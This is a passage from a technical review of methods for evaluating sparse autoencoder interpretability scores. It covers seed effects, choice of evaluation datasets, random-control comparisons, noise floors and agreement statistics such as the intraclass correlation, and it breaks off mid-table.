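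The two studies of seeds also differ in their setups. Song and colleagues used half as many features on Pythia-160M as Paulo and Belrose, took activations from a different part of the network and chose each architecture's settings to give the highest PW-MCC. Smaller SAEs shared more features in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, so some of the difference in consistency is probably real. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found TopK and the related BatchTopK to be the most consistent of seven variants. Choosing the settings for consistency may have favoured some variants, so it is still unclear which architecture is more consistent.

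Frequent features are more stable across seeds. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained, the average similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. Training data may therefore affect stability by changing how often each feature occurs. For example, features for stripes might recur in every SAE trained on images of zebras but in only some of those trained on images of landscapes. Song and colleagues did not test this, since they varied only the seed.

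According to a theorem in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE trained on a random part of a dataset will, with enough data, learn the same features as one trained on all of it. This requires that both SAEs have the same training objective, that the losses on the samples approach the loss on the whole distribution, that training finds the best solution, and that only one set of features is best. Differences between seeds suggest that at least one of the last two conditions fails in practice. Changing the dataset also breaks the first condition, because the average loss over animal photographs is a different objective from the average loss over a catalogue. SAEs trained on these two datasets could therefore learn different features even with perfect training and unlimited data.

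To show that the dataset matters, researchers should compare how many features SAEs share when trained on different datasets with how many they share when trained on the same dataset with different seeds. Suppose SAEs trained on animals share 30% of their features with SAEs trained on the catalogue. If two SAEs trained on animals share only 33%, and so do two trained on the catalogue, changing the dataset has little more effect than changing the seed. If the SAEs within each group share 70%, the dataset has a large effect.

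The SAEs in these comparisons should have different seeds, because starting from the same weights can make their features match. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why other researchers found good matches between its layers. The same problem may affect the figures for 5 million and 50 million tokens above. In two of the three example pairs printed in the paper, the matched features have the same position in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely with independent starting weights. SAEs with independent starting weights might therefore overlap even less.

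Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a stable PW-MCC. Estimating a small training effect on an interpretability score can take more runs, as the invented table showed. Scores for single concepts may be noisier still. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found, in ten runs on synthetic data, that the seed could substantially change how well the best single feature matched a concept.

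### Choosing the evaluation datasets

A crossed design with two collections shows whether the evaluation data matter, but not how far a result generalizes to other data. Four kinds of evaluation dataset help to establish that. The table gives examples for researchers who want to apply an SAE trained on animal photographs to pictures from wildlife cameras.

| Evaluation dataset | Example | What a drop suggests |
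|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the training collection | Photographs set aside before training | The SAE or the descriptions fit particular training images, or the sample is too small |
| Similar collection | Animal photographs from another website | The features or labels depend on the habits of one collection, such as how it frames animals |
| Distant collection | Drawings of animals, or the shop catalogue | The features respond to only one form of the concept, or the concept is missing |
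| Intended use | Night-time pictures from wildlife cameras | The score does not support this use |

The held-out score is the baseline for the other three, because comparing them with the score on the training images would mix the effect of overfitting with that of new data.

A drop may also come from the base model. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ImageNet activations, then trained a linear classifier on the SAE's code to recognise ImageNet's classes. For comparison, they trained a second classifier directly on the base model's activations. They tested both classifiers on four other datasets with ImageNet classes. The table shows the accuracy for DINOv2.

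| Test images | DINOv2 alone | DINOv2 with SAE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| Pencil sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Photographs selected to be difficult (ImageNet-A) | 58.2% | 61.8% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures (ImageNet-R) | 75.2% | 66.3% |

With the SAE, accuracy falls by about 20 points on sketches and 18 points on artworks. DINOv2 alone loses 21 points on sketches, so the SAE adds nothing to that drop. On artworks, DINOv2 alone loses only 8 points, so more than half of the drop comes from the SAE.

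Olson and colleagues conclude that SAEs improve generalization to unfamiliar images, but their results vary with the base model. With DINOv2, the SAE helped on three of the four collections. With CLIP, it helped on new photographs and slightly on sketches but hurt on the other two collections, and with a ResNet trained only on ImageNet, it hurt on all four. These results are for one SAE setting, and they measure classification, so they don't show whether people would find the features as clear on sketches as on photographs.

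In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used ready-made SAEs, so only the data for selecting and testing features changed. They looked for features of the language model Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They selected the best features on 2,000 questions from SQuAD, in which each question comes with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. These features were about 80% accurate on other SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a linear classifier trained on the model's activations.

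Heindrich and colleagues then tested the selected features on four other datasets. In the later of the two layers they studied, a few features matched the linear classifier on IDK, a dataset in the style of SQuAD. The features did badly on BoolQ, which also pairs passages with questions but asks for a yes or no. Several features did very well on equations, some of which contained an unknown variable, even though equations look much less like SQuAD than BoolQ does. Similarity to SQuAD was therefore a poor guide to how well the features would transfer.

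Measuring the distance between datasets is therefore safer than judging it by eye. One possible measure is the variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, as in the study of feature drift. Researchers should rank the datasets by distance before they see the interpretability scores, or they may be tempted to call any dataset with a low score "distant".

The experiment also shows that a drop can come from choosing the wrong feature. In the earlier layer, the SAE had good features for BoolQ, the equations and a test about celebrities, but these were not the ones that did best on SQuAD. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Repeating the selection on the new dataset can show whether the SAE lacks a good feature or the first selection missed it.

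The dataset used for selection also needs variety. When Heindrich and colleagues selected features on BoolQ instead, performance was considerably worse. They point out that BoolQ's unanswerable questions all pair a question with the passage from a similar example. A feature could do well on them by detecting the mismatch, which is only one reason a question may have no answer.

When the evaluation data differ greatly from the training data, it also matters whether they contain the feature's concept. A dog feature should stay inactive on satellite images but activate on drawings of dogs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* therefore separates three abilities: rejecting unfamiliar inputs, staying accurate on familiar concepts and recognising a concept that was absent from training.

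The study tested rejection by generating artificial activations outside the range of the real data. The groups of features chosen for the ten ImageNet classes were wrongly active on only 2.2% of these activations. This is weak evidence about real images, because artificial points in random directions may be easier to reject than pictures of similar animals. Rejection became stricter when artificial points made up a larger share of the data used to choose features, but the error on familiar images also rose, from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for TopK SAEs.

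To test recognition, the study removed all images of tench from the SAE's training data. This created a crossed design, in which SAEs trained with and without tench were each scored on tench and on the other nine classes. The effect was almost entirely an interaction between training and evaluation data. Errors on the other classes changed by at most 0.012, but the best F1 for tench fell from 0.98 to 0.80 for TopK SAEs and from 0.87 to 0.74 for ReLU SAEs.

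The SAEs could still detect tench because features learned from other classes, used together, picked out many of the tench images. For ReLU, the combination had a precision of 0.94 but found only 61% of the tench images. Someone who checked only the images that activated it would see almost nothing but tench, and would not notice the 39% it missed. The result may be unusually good, because tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate in the base model's activations.

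The dataset for the intended use should be split into two parts, one for choosing features and revising descriptions and the other for the final score. If that score is low but the score on the similar collection is high, new training data may help. Researchers can test this by training a second group of SAEs on images like those from the wildlife cameras, with the same number of images and several seeds, and scoring both groups on the second part. If the new SAEs do no better, the base model, the labels or the scorer is more likely to be causing the low score than the SAE's training data.

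## Control comparisons to run on every dataset

A score that barely changes between datasets may not be evidence that the SAE learned anything. Suppose an SAE trained on the animal photographs has a mean detection score of 0.80 on the animals and 0.79 on the catalogue. If an SAE with random directions scores 0.79 and 0.78, the consistency across datasets comes from something both SAEs share, such as the base model, the sparsity of the code or an easy test.

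A control makes one part of the system random and keeps the rest. Beating it shows that the randomised part matters for the score.

| Control | What stays the same | What becomes random | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled activations | How often and how strongly each feature activates | Which inputs activate it | The feature responds to something in the inputs |
| Untrained SAE | Base model, number of features, sparsity | Encoder and decoder | Training the SAE raised the score |
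| Frozen random decoder | As above, with a trained encoder | Directions of the features | Learning the directions raised the score |
| SAE on a randomly initialised base model | Design of the base model, training of the SAE | Weights of the base model | The score depends on what the base model learned |

### Shuffled activations and untrained SAEs

Shuffling is the cheapest control because it needs no new training. For the monosemanticity score, it gives the uniform level. For labelled concepts, suppose a feature is active on a fraction a of the images and a concept appears in a fraction π. After shuffling, the feature's precision is about π and its hit rate about a, so its F1 is about

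2aπ / (a + π)

With a = 2% and π = 12%, this is 0.03. Keeping the best match inflates scores, so researchers should repeat the whole search on the shuffled data. For the same reason, a shuffled test of written explanations needs new descriptions.

The shuffling method also matters. If researchers move each image's whole code to another image, features that were active together stay together, so the Tversky score, which compares only codes, wouldn't change. Shuffling each feature separately across images breaks the links between features as well as the link between each image and its code.

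An untrained SAE is a harder control to beat because similar inputs have similar activations, so they tend to activate the same random features. The comparison is fair only if the untrained SAE is as sparse as the trained one.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built a control with random weights for a public SAE with 16,000 features on the language model Gemma-2-2B. He chose one activation threshold for all the control's features so that about 125 were active per token, as in the trained SAE. He also tested the trained SAE with a shuffled decoder, in which each feature keeps its activations but gets another feature's direction.

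The tests came from the widely used SAEBench collection. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few features to detect a concept. RAVEL swaps feature activations to change one fact in the model's output, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language.

| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Untrained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autointerpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
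| Sparse probing (five features) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Although the untrained SAE scored clearly lower on all three tests, its scores of 0.694 for autointerpretability and 0.744 for probing could be mistaken for those of a weak but meaningful SAE. Shuffling the decoder changed only the RAVEL score, because the other two tests use activations and don't use the decoder's directions. The monosemanticity score and F1 also use only activations. Someone who wants to steer a model by adding a feature's direction therefore needs a test that uses the decoder, even if the feature scores well on the other tests.

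### Frozen parts in language models

A frozen random decoder tests whether a score requires learned directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones:

- The **frozen decoder** keeps its random directions while the encoder trains.
- The **soft-frozen decoder** can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.
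- The **frozen encoder** keeps its random weights, so only the thresholds and the decoder train.

Most of the SAEs had 73,728 features and were trained on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of OpenWebText. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features, averaged over three seeds. "Causal editing" refers to the RAVEL test.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing (one feature) | Causal editing |
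|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match trained SAEs, because the controls scored 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on autointerpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But these scores come from different controls. The probing score is from the frozen decoder and the editing score is from the soft-frozen decoder. Neither control comes close to the trained SAE on every test, and the frozen decoder is far behind on both reconstruction and editing.

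The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 because ordinary training also moves directions slowly. After 5% of the training, one of their SAEs already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they started. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

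They also compared trained SAEs with the controls across three model layers and two SAE architectures. The trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds per SAE, a non-significant result doesn't show that two scores are equal.

For autointerpretability, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the trained SAE 0.90. Half of the test texts were random ones on which the feature was inactive, which makes the test easy and leaves little room for a better SAE to score higher. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. This fits the result for Chanin's untrained SAE. A trained encoder can pick out real patterns in the activations even if the decoder directions are random. The frozen-decoder results therefore show that an SAE can score well without learned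 decoder directions, but not that it can score well without any training.

Evidence for images is thinner. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and untrained SAEs on four layers of CLIP by looking at the ImageNet pictures that activated rare features. Some trained features showed clearer concepts on two layers, but many were ambiguous on the other two. They didn't score the features, so the size of the difference is unknown.

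They present their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs. They recommend running all three controls with several seeds and interpreting the gap for each metric separately. The language-model SAEs were all trained on one text collection, so the experiments don't show whether the gaps would be similar with other data.

### Randomly initialised base models

An SAE can also find structure in an untrained base model. A network with random weights still gives different words different activations, so an SAE feature can form for one particular word even though the network has learned nothing about the word's meaning. In images, a random network can preserve differences in colour and brightness.

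One control is to train SAEs on a randomly initialized transformer, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. According to Benson and colleagues, these SAEs scored about as well as those for trained transformers. If so, a good score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the base model learned, although the feature may still describe the input correctly.

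Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), who created *SAEBench*, later ran a similar comparison on the language model Pythia-1B. SAEs on the trained model generally scored significantly higher than those on the random one. The exception was targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which removes the features linked to one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.

Karvonen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from either result, because most of their metrics are meant to compare SAEs on the same model. TPP measures changes in accuracy, and classifiers on a random model start from a much lower accuracy, so the exception may come from the scale of the metric. Still, their result shows that when one score fails this control, the others don't all fail it too.

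The control also needs repeating on each dataset. A random base model may do well when colour alone separates the concepts, as with tomatoes and grass, but it can't rely on colour when the images are pencil sketches.

### Sparsity and training in satellite data

Benson and colleagues used the frozen-decoder control to separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of training. They studied AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that turn a year of satellite data into one vector for each 10-metre pixel of land, with 64 numbers per vector in AlphaEarth and 128 in Tessera. The main SAEs had 1,024 features, with about 16 active per pixel. The control was a BatchTopK SAE of the same size and sparsity, with a trained encoder and fixed random decoder directions.

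They trained three SAE variants on patches of land from around the world and tested them on other patches. The table compares one variant, Matryoshka, with the control. The visual score is the monosemanticity score. The geographic score replaces image similarity with closeness on the map, calculated as exp(−d / 500 km), where d is the distance between two places.

| Measure | AlphaEarth, trained | AlphaEarth, frozen | Tessera, trained | Tessera, frozen |
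|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features matching at most one concept group | 88% | 89% | 93% | 97% |
| Variance explained | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Visual score (uniform level 0.262) | 0.463 | 0.437 | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Geographic score (uniform level 0.008) | 0.134 | 0.102 | 0.118 | 0.063 |

For the concept test, Benson and colleagues sorted classes from 14 maps of land cover, roads, soils and landforms into 20 groups, such as water and cropland. A feature matches a group if its activations separate any of the group's classes from other pixels with an AUROC of at least 0.65. A low AUROC also counts if the feature can be used to identify a class because it is inactive there. Raw AlphaEarth dimensions matched a median of 12 groups, so the SAE features look far more specific.

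The control shows that this comes from sparsity. If a feature is active on a fraction h of a class's pixels and nowhere else, its AUROC is 0.5 + h/2, because ties count as half. Reaching 0.65 requires h = 0.3, but with 16 of 1,024 features active, an average feature is active on 1.6% of pixels. Most features therefore match no group, whatever their directions. Of the trained Matryoshka features on AlphaEarth, 80% matched none and 8% matched exactly one. The features that matched none still pass a test of "at most one concept", even though they represent no concept in the maps.

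The finer spatial scale of trained features doesn't require learned directions either. A typical raw dimension changes mainly over distances of more than 1,000 km, while a typical trained feature changes over 20 to 33 km, but the control's features also change over about 23 km.

The control did much worse on reconstruction, however. On AlphaEarth, it left 22% of the variance unexplained, about eight times as much as the 2.7% left by the best trained SAE. Since both SAEs had the same size and sparsity, Benson and colleagues attribute the improvement to learned directions. The properties they attribute to sparsity could also depend on the encoder, which is trained in both SAEs.

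Better reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has learned the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features that occurred at very different rates. Three of the four SAE architectures they tested explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

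The two monosemanticity scores fall between these cases because sparsity and training both raise them. On AlphaEarth, the frozen decoder's raw visual score was about 93–94% of the trained SAEs' scores. With the uniform level subtracted from both, the frozen decoder reached 83–87% of the trained visual score and 69–81% of the trained geographic score, depending on the SAE variant. On Tessera, it reached 64–66% of the visual score and 50–63% of the geographic score.

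The trained SAEs still had higher means than every control seed on both scores and both base models. The highest-scoring single feature didn't reliably separate trained SAEs from controls. One complication is that the means exclude features active on fewer than 20 patches. For the geographic score on AlphaEarth, this left 464 to 1,022 features in the trained SAEs and about 880 in the controls, so the means cover different shares of each SAE.

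A control's score can change more between datasets than the trained SAE's score does. With 16 active features, trained SAEs explained 97% of the variance on AlphaEarth and 87% on Copernicus-FM, another set of satellite embeddings, with 768 numbers per vector. The frozen decoder explained 78% on AlphaEarth and 12% on Copernicus-FM. Running the control only on AlphaEarth would therefore have led to a large underestimate of what training contributed on Copernicus-FM.

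Benson and colleagues used the distance between a new pixel and a model's training pixels to predict where the model would misjudge tree height. Measuring that distance in the SAE's code instead of the original vectors improved its rank correlation with the model's errors by 0.17 on AlphaEarth and 0.21 on Tessera. An untrained random code of the same size and sparsity improved it by 0.19 on AlphaEarth and 0.07 on Tessera, so the learned features seem to have helped only on Tessera.

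### How much scores move by chance

Researchers need to know how much a score varies when the SAE stays the same before they interpret a gap between a trained SAE and a control, or between two datasets. Chanin measured this by running each SAEBench test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the evaluation seed. For autointerpretability, the seed affects which 1,000 features the test samples.

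If one run of a test has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of s√2. Because he estimated s from only five runs, Chanin multiplies this by 2.78, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest reliable difference between two single runs is then

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The table gives this noise floor for several tests. The sae-probes test is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether removing features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue, such as gender when identifying a profession.

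| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes (one feature) | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing (one feature) | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR (10 features) | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP (10 features) | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

At this setting, TPP's noise floor is larger than its score. sae-probes is much less noisy, which suggests that averaging over many datasets helps, although sae-probes also fits its classifiers more carefully.

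These floors depend on the sample size. When Chanin scored 200 features instead of 1,000, the standard deviation for autointerpretability was about 0.01, which puts the floor near 0.04. Korznikov and colleagues also scored 200 features, in a single run. If their noise was similar, the gap between 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder is too small to show whether training helped.

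Averaging several runs lowers the floor. With R runs per score, the √2 in Chanin's formula becomes √(2/R), with 2R − 2 degrees of freedom. The floor is then about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. Chanin quotes 1.6s and 1.0s, but these don't follow from the formula.

A test with low noise can still be invalid, so Chanin also checked whether scores rise during training and whether they follow the true quality of SAEs on synthetic data. TPP and SCR failed both checks. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. On synthetic data, TPP at its standard setting of 10 features had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions, and SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends using neither, and agreement between datasets wouldn't make them valid.

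Sparse probing scores on the synthetic data correlated with true quality at 0.48 to 0.87 for tasks that involved features the SAEs could be expected to learn. This check can't cover autointerpretability, which needs real text.

Scores vary with the training seed as well as the evaluation seed. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three training seeds each, and only seven of 34 metrics differed between the variants by more than chance: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes, and RAVEL. A difference can therefore exceed the noise from evaluation seeds and still be due to the training seed.

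All of Chanin's floors are for comparing two SAEs on the same data. For two datasets, the noise may differ, so the evaluation needs several seeds on each. If the standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, and each mean comes from R runs, the floor is

t × √((s₁² + s₂²) / R)

where t is about 2.3 for five runs. With a standard deviation of 0.004 on both datasets and five runs each, the floor is 0.006. Researchers shouldn't interpret a smaller difference between the datasets as an effect of the data.

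### Reporting the margin over the control

A report should give the margin on each dataset, which is the SAE's score minus the control's score there, alongside the two scores themselves. For the invented SAE, the detection scores might be:

| | Animals | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Frozen random decoder | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Margin | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Learned directions make a clear difference only on the animals, even though the SAE's raw scores look equally good on both collections. Raw scores can also differ when the margin over the control is the same. If the trained SAE scored 0.70 on the catalogue and the control scored 0.60, the margin would be 0.10 on both collections. The lower raw score would then suggest that the catalogue is harder, rather than that the features fail to transfer.

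A margin combines two noisy scores, so the difference between two margins combines four. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.004 and is averaged over five runs, the noise floor is about 0.008 for that difference, compared with 0.006 for a single margin. Training both the SAE and the control with several seeds would show whether the margin also persists across training runs.

The trained SAE and the control should have the same number of features and be trained on the same data. Even if their sparsity matches on the training data, it can still differ on other datasets, so a report should also give the number of active features for both SAEs on each evaluation dataset. Both SAEs need the same rule for excluding rare features.

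The uniform level cancels out of the margin between the SAE's and the control's monosemanticity scores, but comparing margins across datasets with different levels still requires dividing each by one minus its dataset's level, as in the earlier adjustment. When both the SAE and the control score close to the maximum, as they can on detection with random negatives, a harder test is more informative than any rescaling.

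The control should match the claim. Beating shuffled activations is enough to claim that a feature responds to content. A claim that training the SAE improved the score requires comparison with an untrained SAE, and a claim about learned directions requires comparison with an SAE that has a frozen decoder. Claims about what the base model has learned require comparison with a randomly initialised base model. If the margin over the relevant control is below the noise floor on a dataset, the evidence doesn't support the claim for that dataset, even if the raw scores agree closely across datasets.

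## Measuring agreement between datasets

An SAE's mean score can exceed its control's by the same margin on the animal photographs and the catalogue even if different features score high on each. Researchers who select particular features, for example to steer a model, need to know whether those features keep their scores. This requires statistics that compare each feature's scores across datasets.

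### Five statistics on a small table

Suppose six features of one SAE get these detection scores on the animal photographs, on drawings of animals and on the catalogue.

| Feature | Animals | Drawings | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dogs | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Spots | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Grass | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Red | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Circles | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
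| Mean | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The mean score differs by 0.10 between animals and drawings and is the same for animals and catalogue. Comparing only the means misses how the ranking of features changes from animals to catalogue. The dog feature falls from second place to last, and the feature for red rises from fifth to second.

Rank correlation detects such changes. For n features without tied scores, where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks, Spearman's version is

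ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Between the animals and catalogue datasets, the features' ranks differ by 2, 4, 2, 0, 3 and 1, so Σd² is 34 and ρ is 1 − 204/210 = 0.03. Between animals and drawings, every feature keeps its rank, so ρ is 1 despite the 0.10 fall in scores.

Variance decomposition measures both kinds of change. With two datasets, it splits the spread of the scores into three parts:

- F, the stable differences between features, is the covariance of the two columns.
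- E, the changes that affect features differently, is half the variance of the differences between the columns.
- S, the shift that affects all features equally, is half the squared difference in means, minus E/n. A negative result counts as 0.

For animals and drawings, F is 0.014, E is 0 and S is 0.005, so stable differences make up 74% of the total and the shift 26%. For animals and catalogue, F is 0.0015, E is 0.0125 and S is 0, so stable differences make up only 11%.

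The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance due to F. It comes in several forms, which treat the shift differently:

agreement ICC = F / (F + S + E)

consistency ICC = F / (F + E)

For the drawings, the agreement ICC is 0.74 and the consistency ICC is 1. For the catalogue, both are 0.11. The one-way ICC treats any systematic shift as noise instead of estimating it separately. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all three forms. If they are nearly equal, there is no systematic shift, but if the consistency ICC is larger than the agreement ICC, there is a shift and the one-way ICC is misleading.

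Jaccard lift compares only the top k features on each dataset. It divides the number of features in both top-k lists by the number in at least one, then divides this overlap by the overlap expected by chance, which for N features is about k / (2N − k). With k = 2 and N = 6, the expected overlap is about 0.2. Stripes and dogs are the top two features on both the animals and the drawings, so the overlap is 1 and the lift is 1 / 0.2 = 5. Spots and red are the top two on the catalogue, so its lift with the animals is 0.

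### Why similar features lower the ICC

The ICC depends on how much the features differ from one another as well as on how repeatable their scores are. Suppose each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and there is no shift. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is

0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.80

If researchers discard the unclear features, the standard deviation of the true scores might fall to 0.03. The ICC would then be 0.26, even though each remaining score is as repeatable as before. Two ICCs are therefore comparable only if the features' true scores vary by similar amounts, and a report should give the standard deviation of the scores next to each ICC.

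In extreme cases, the ICC estimate is negative. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* reports an ICC of −0.123 between two AI raters for a model that both scored near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this value to ratings that varied too little for the ICC to detect consistent differences, rather than to agreement worse than chance.

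### Four corpora, two language models

In their July 2026 study, van der Ben and colleagues applied these statistics to autointerpretability scores. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the multilingual Apertus-8B, with 16,384 and 65,536 features. For each experiment they aimed for about 250 active features, and they changed one part of the scoring at a time:

- **Corpus:** the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code, with 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each.
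- **Draw:** five random samples of ten texts from the 100 in the Pile that activate the feature most strongly.
- **Explainer:** descriptions by Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original description and three rewordings of it.

The table gives the ICCs, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second. The draw ICCs are one-way, and the others are agreement ICCs.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
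|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028, 0.155 | 0.151, 0.414 | 0.076, 0.018 | 0.122, 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021, −0.049 | 0.178, 0.071 | 0.349, 0.162 | −0.010, −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568, 0.435 | 0.747, 0.846 | 0.295, 0.129 | 0.480, 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860, 0.930 | 0.824, 0.926 | 0.240, 0.267 | 0.650, 0.849 |

Rewording a description hardly affects simulation or detection, but changing the texts affects every score. To see what the numbers mean, take two features at random and ask how often the one that scores higher in one condition scores lower in another. If scores follow a normal distribution with correlation r between conditions, this happens in a share of

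1/2 − arcsin(r) / π

of cases. For a correlation of 0.151, as for detection across corpora on Pythia, the share is 45%, close to the 50% of random order. For 0.414, the figure on Apertus, it is 36%.

Comparing a feature's descriptions does not reveal whether its score is unstable. One Pythia feature got nearly identical descriptions in all five draws, each about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from the texts used for scoring, not from changes in the descriptions.

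### A shift shared by all features

Van der Ben and colleagues take the negative ICC for simulation to mean that rankings are less consistent than chance, but their mean scores suggest another cause for the negative value.

| Mean simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

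The means change greatly from draw to draw, and almost identically on two unrelated models. Purity follows the same pattern, with both models' means in the same order across the five draws. Random sampling for each feature separately would not produce this pattern, so something that all features in a draw share must raise or lower their scores together. For example, the random seed may pick the same positions from every feature's list of 100 texts.

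The one-way ICC treats this shift as noise, which is the case that Liljequist and colleagues warn about. The published figures allow a rough correction. Let V be the average variance of scores within a draw, S the variance of the draw means and k the number of draws. The consistency ICC is then approximately

(ICC × (kV + (k − 1)S) + S) / kV

where the ICC on the right is the one-way value. For simulation on Pythia, V is 0.072 and S is 0.057, which gives about 0.12 instead of −0.02. On Apertus, the corrected value is about 0.04. For purity, the values are about 0.12 and 0.01.

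These agreement values are still poor, so the main finding still holds that a feature that scores well on one draw usually doesn't stand out on the next. But much of the instability in simulation scores comes from a shift in the average score between draws. Scoring every SAE on the same draws, or subtracting each draw's mean, may remove that part of the instability.

The ICC for detection is low partly because the scores fall in a narrow range. Within a draw, detection scores on Pythia have a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06, and changing one answer on an activating text moves a score by about that much.

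### Noise or domain-specific features

Van der Ben and colleagues distinguish between noisy scores and domain-specific features as possible explanations for low agreement between corpora. A feature for programming syntax, for example, might deserve a high score on GitHub code and a low one on Wikipedia. Domain specificity can't explain a low ICC between draws from the same corpus.

The paper then argues that domain-specific features can't explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, because both are general web text, so the cause must be noise from sampling the corpora. Its evidence is a top-ten Jaccard lift of 0.68 for simulation on both models, which is below chance.

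The lift of 0.68 is weaker evidence than it appears. In the full results, it is the average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia, not the lift for the Pile and C4, and its confidence interval runs from 0 to 2.63. The average on Apertus is 0.97. Top-ten lists drawn at random from the 190 features active on all four corpora would share about three features in total across the six pairs of lists, and a lift of 0.68 corresponds to sharing about two.

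The argument also has a gap. If two samples from the Pile barely agree with each other, a sample from the Pile can't be expected to agree with one from C4, however similar the corpora are. Poor agreement between the Pile and C4 therefore fits the noise explanation, but it doesn't show that changing the corpus adds noise. It also doesn't rule out domain-specific features, because noise this large would hide them.

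Repeated draws in every corpus would separate the two explanations. E then splits into D, the lasting differences in how features score on each corpus, and W, the noise between draws. Leaving out shifts in the mean, the expected correlations are:

two draws from the same corpus: (F + D) / (F + D + W)

one draw from each of two corpora: F / (F + D + W)

Dividing the second by the first removes W and leaves F / (F + D), the agreement that noiseless scores would have. The table shows this calculation for two invented cases.

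| | Noisy scores | Domain-specific features |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a corpus | 0.20 | 0.80 |
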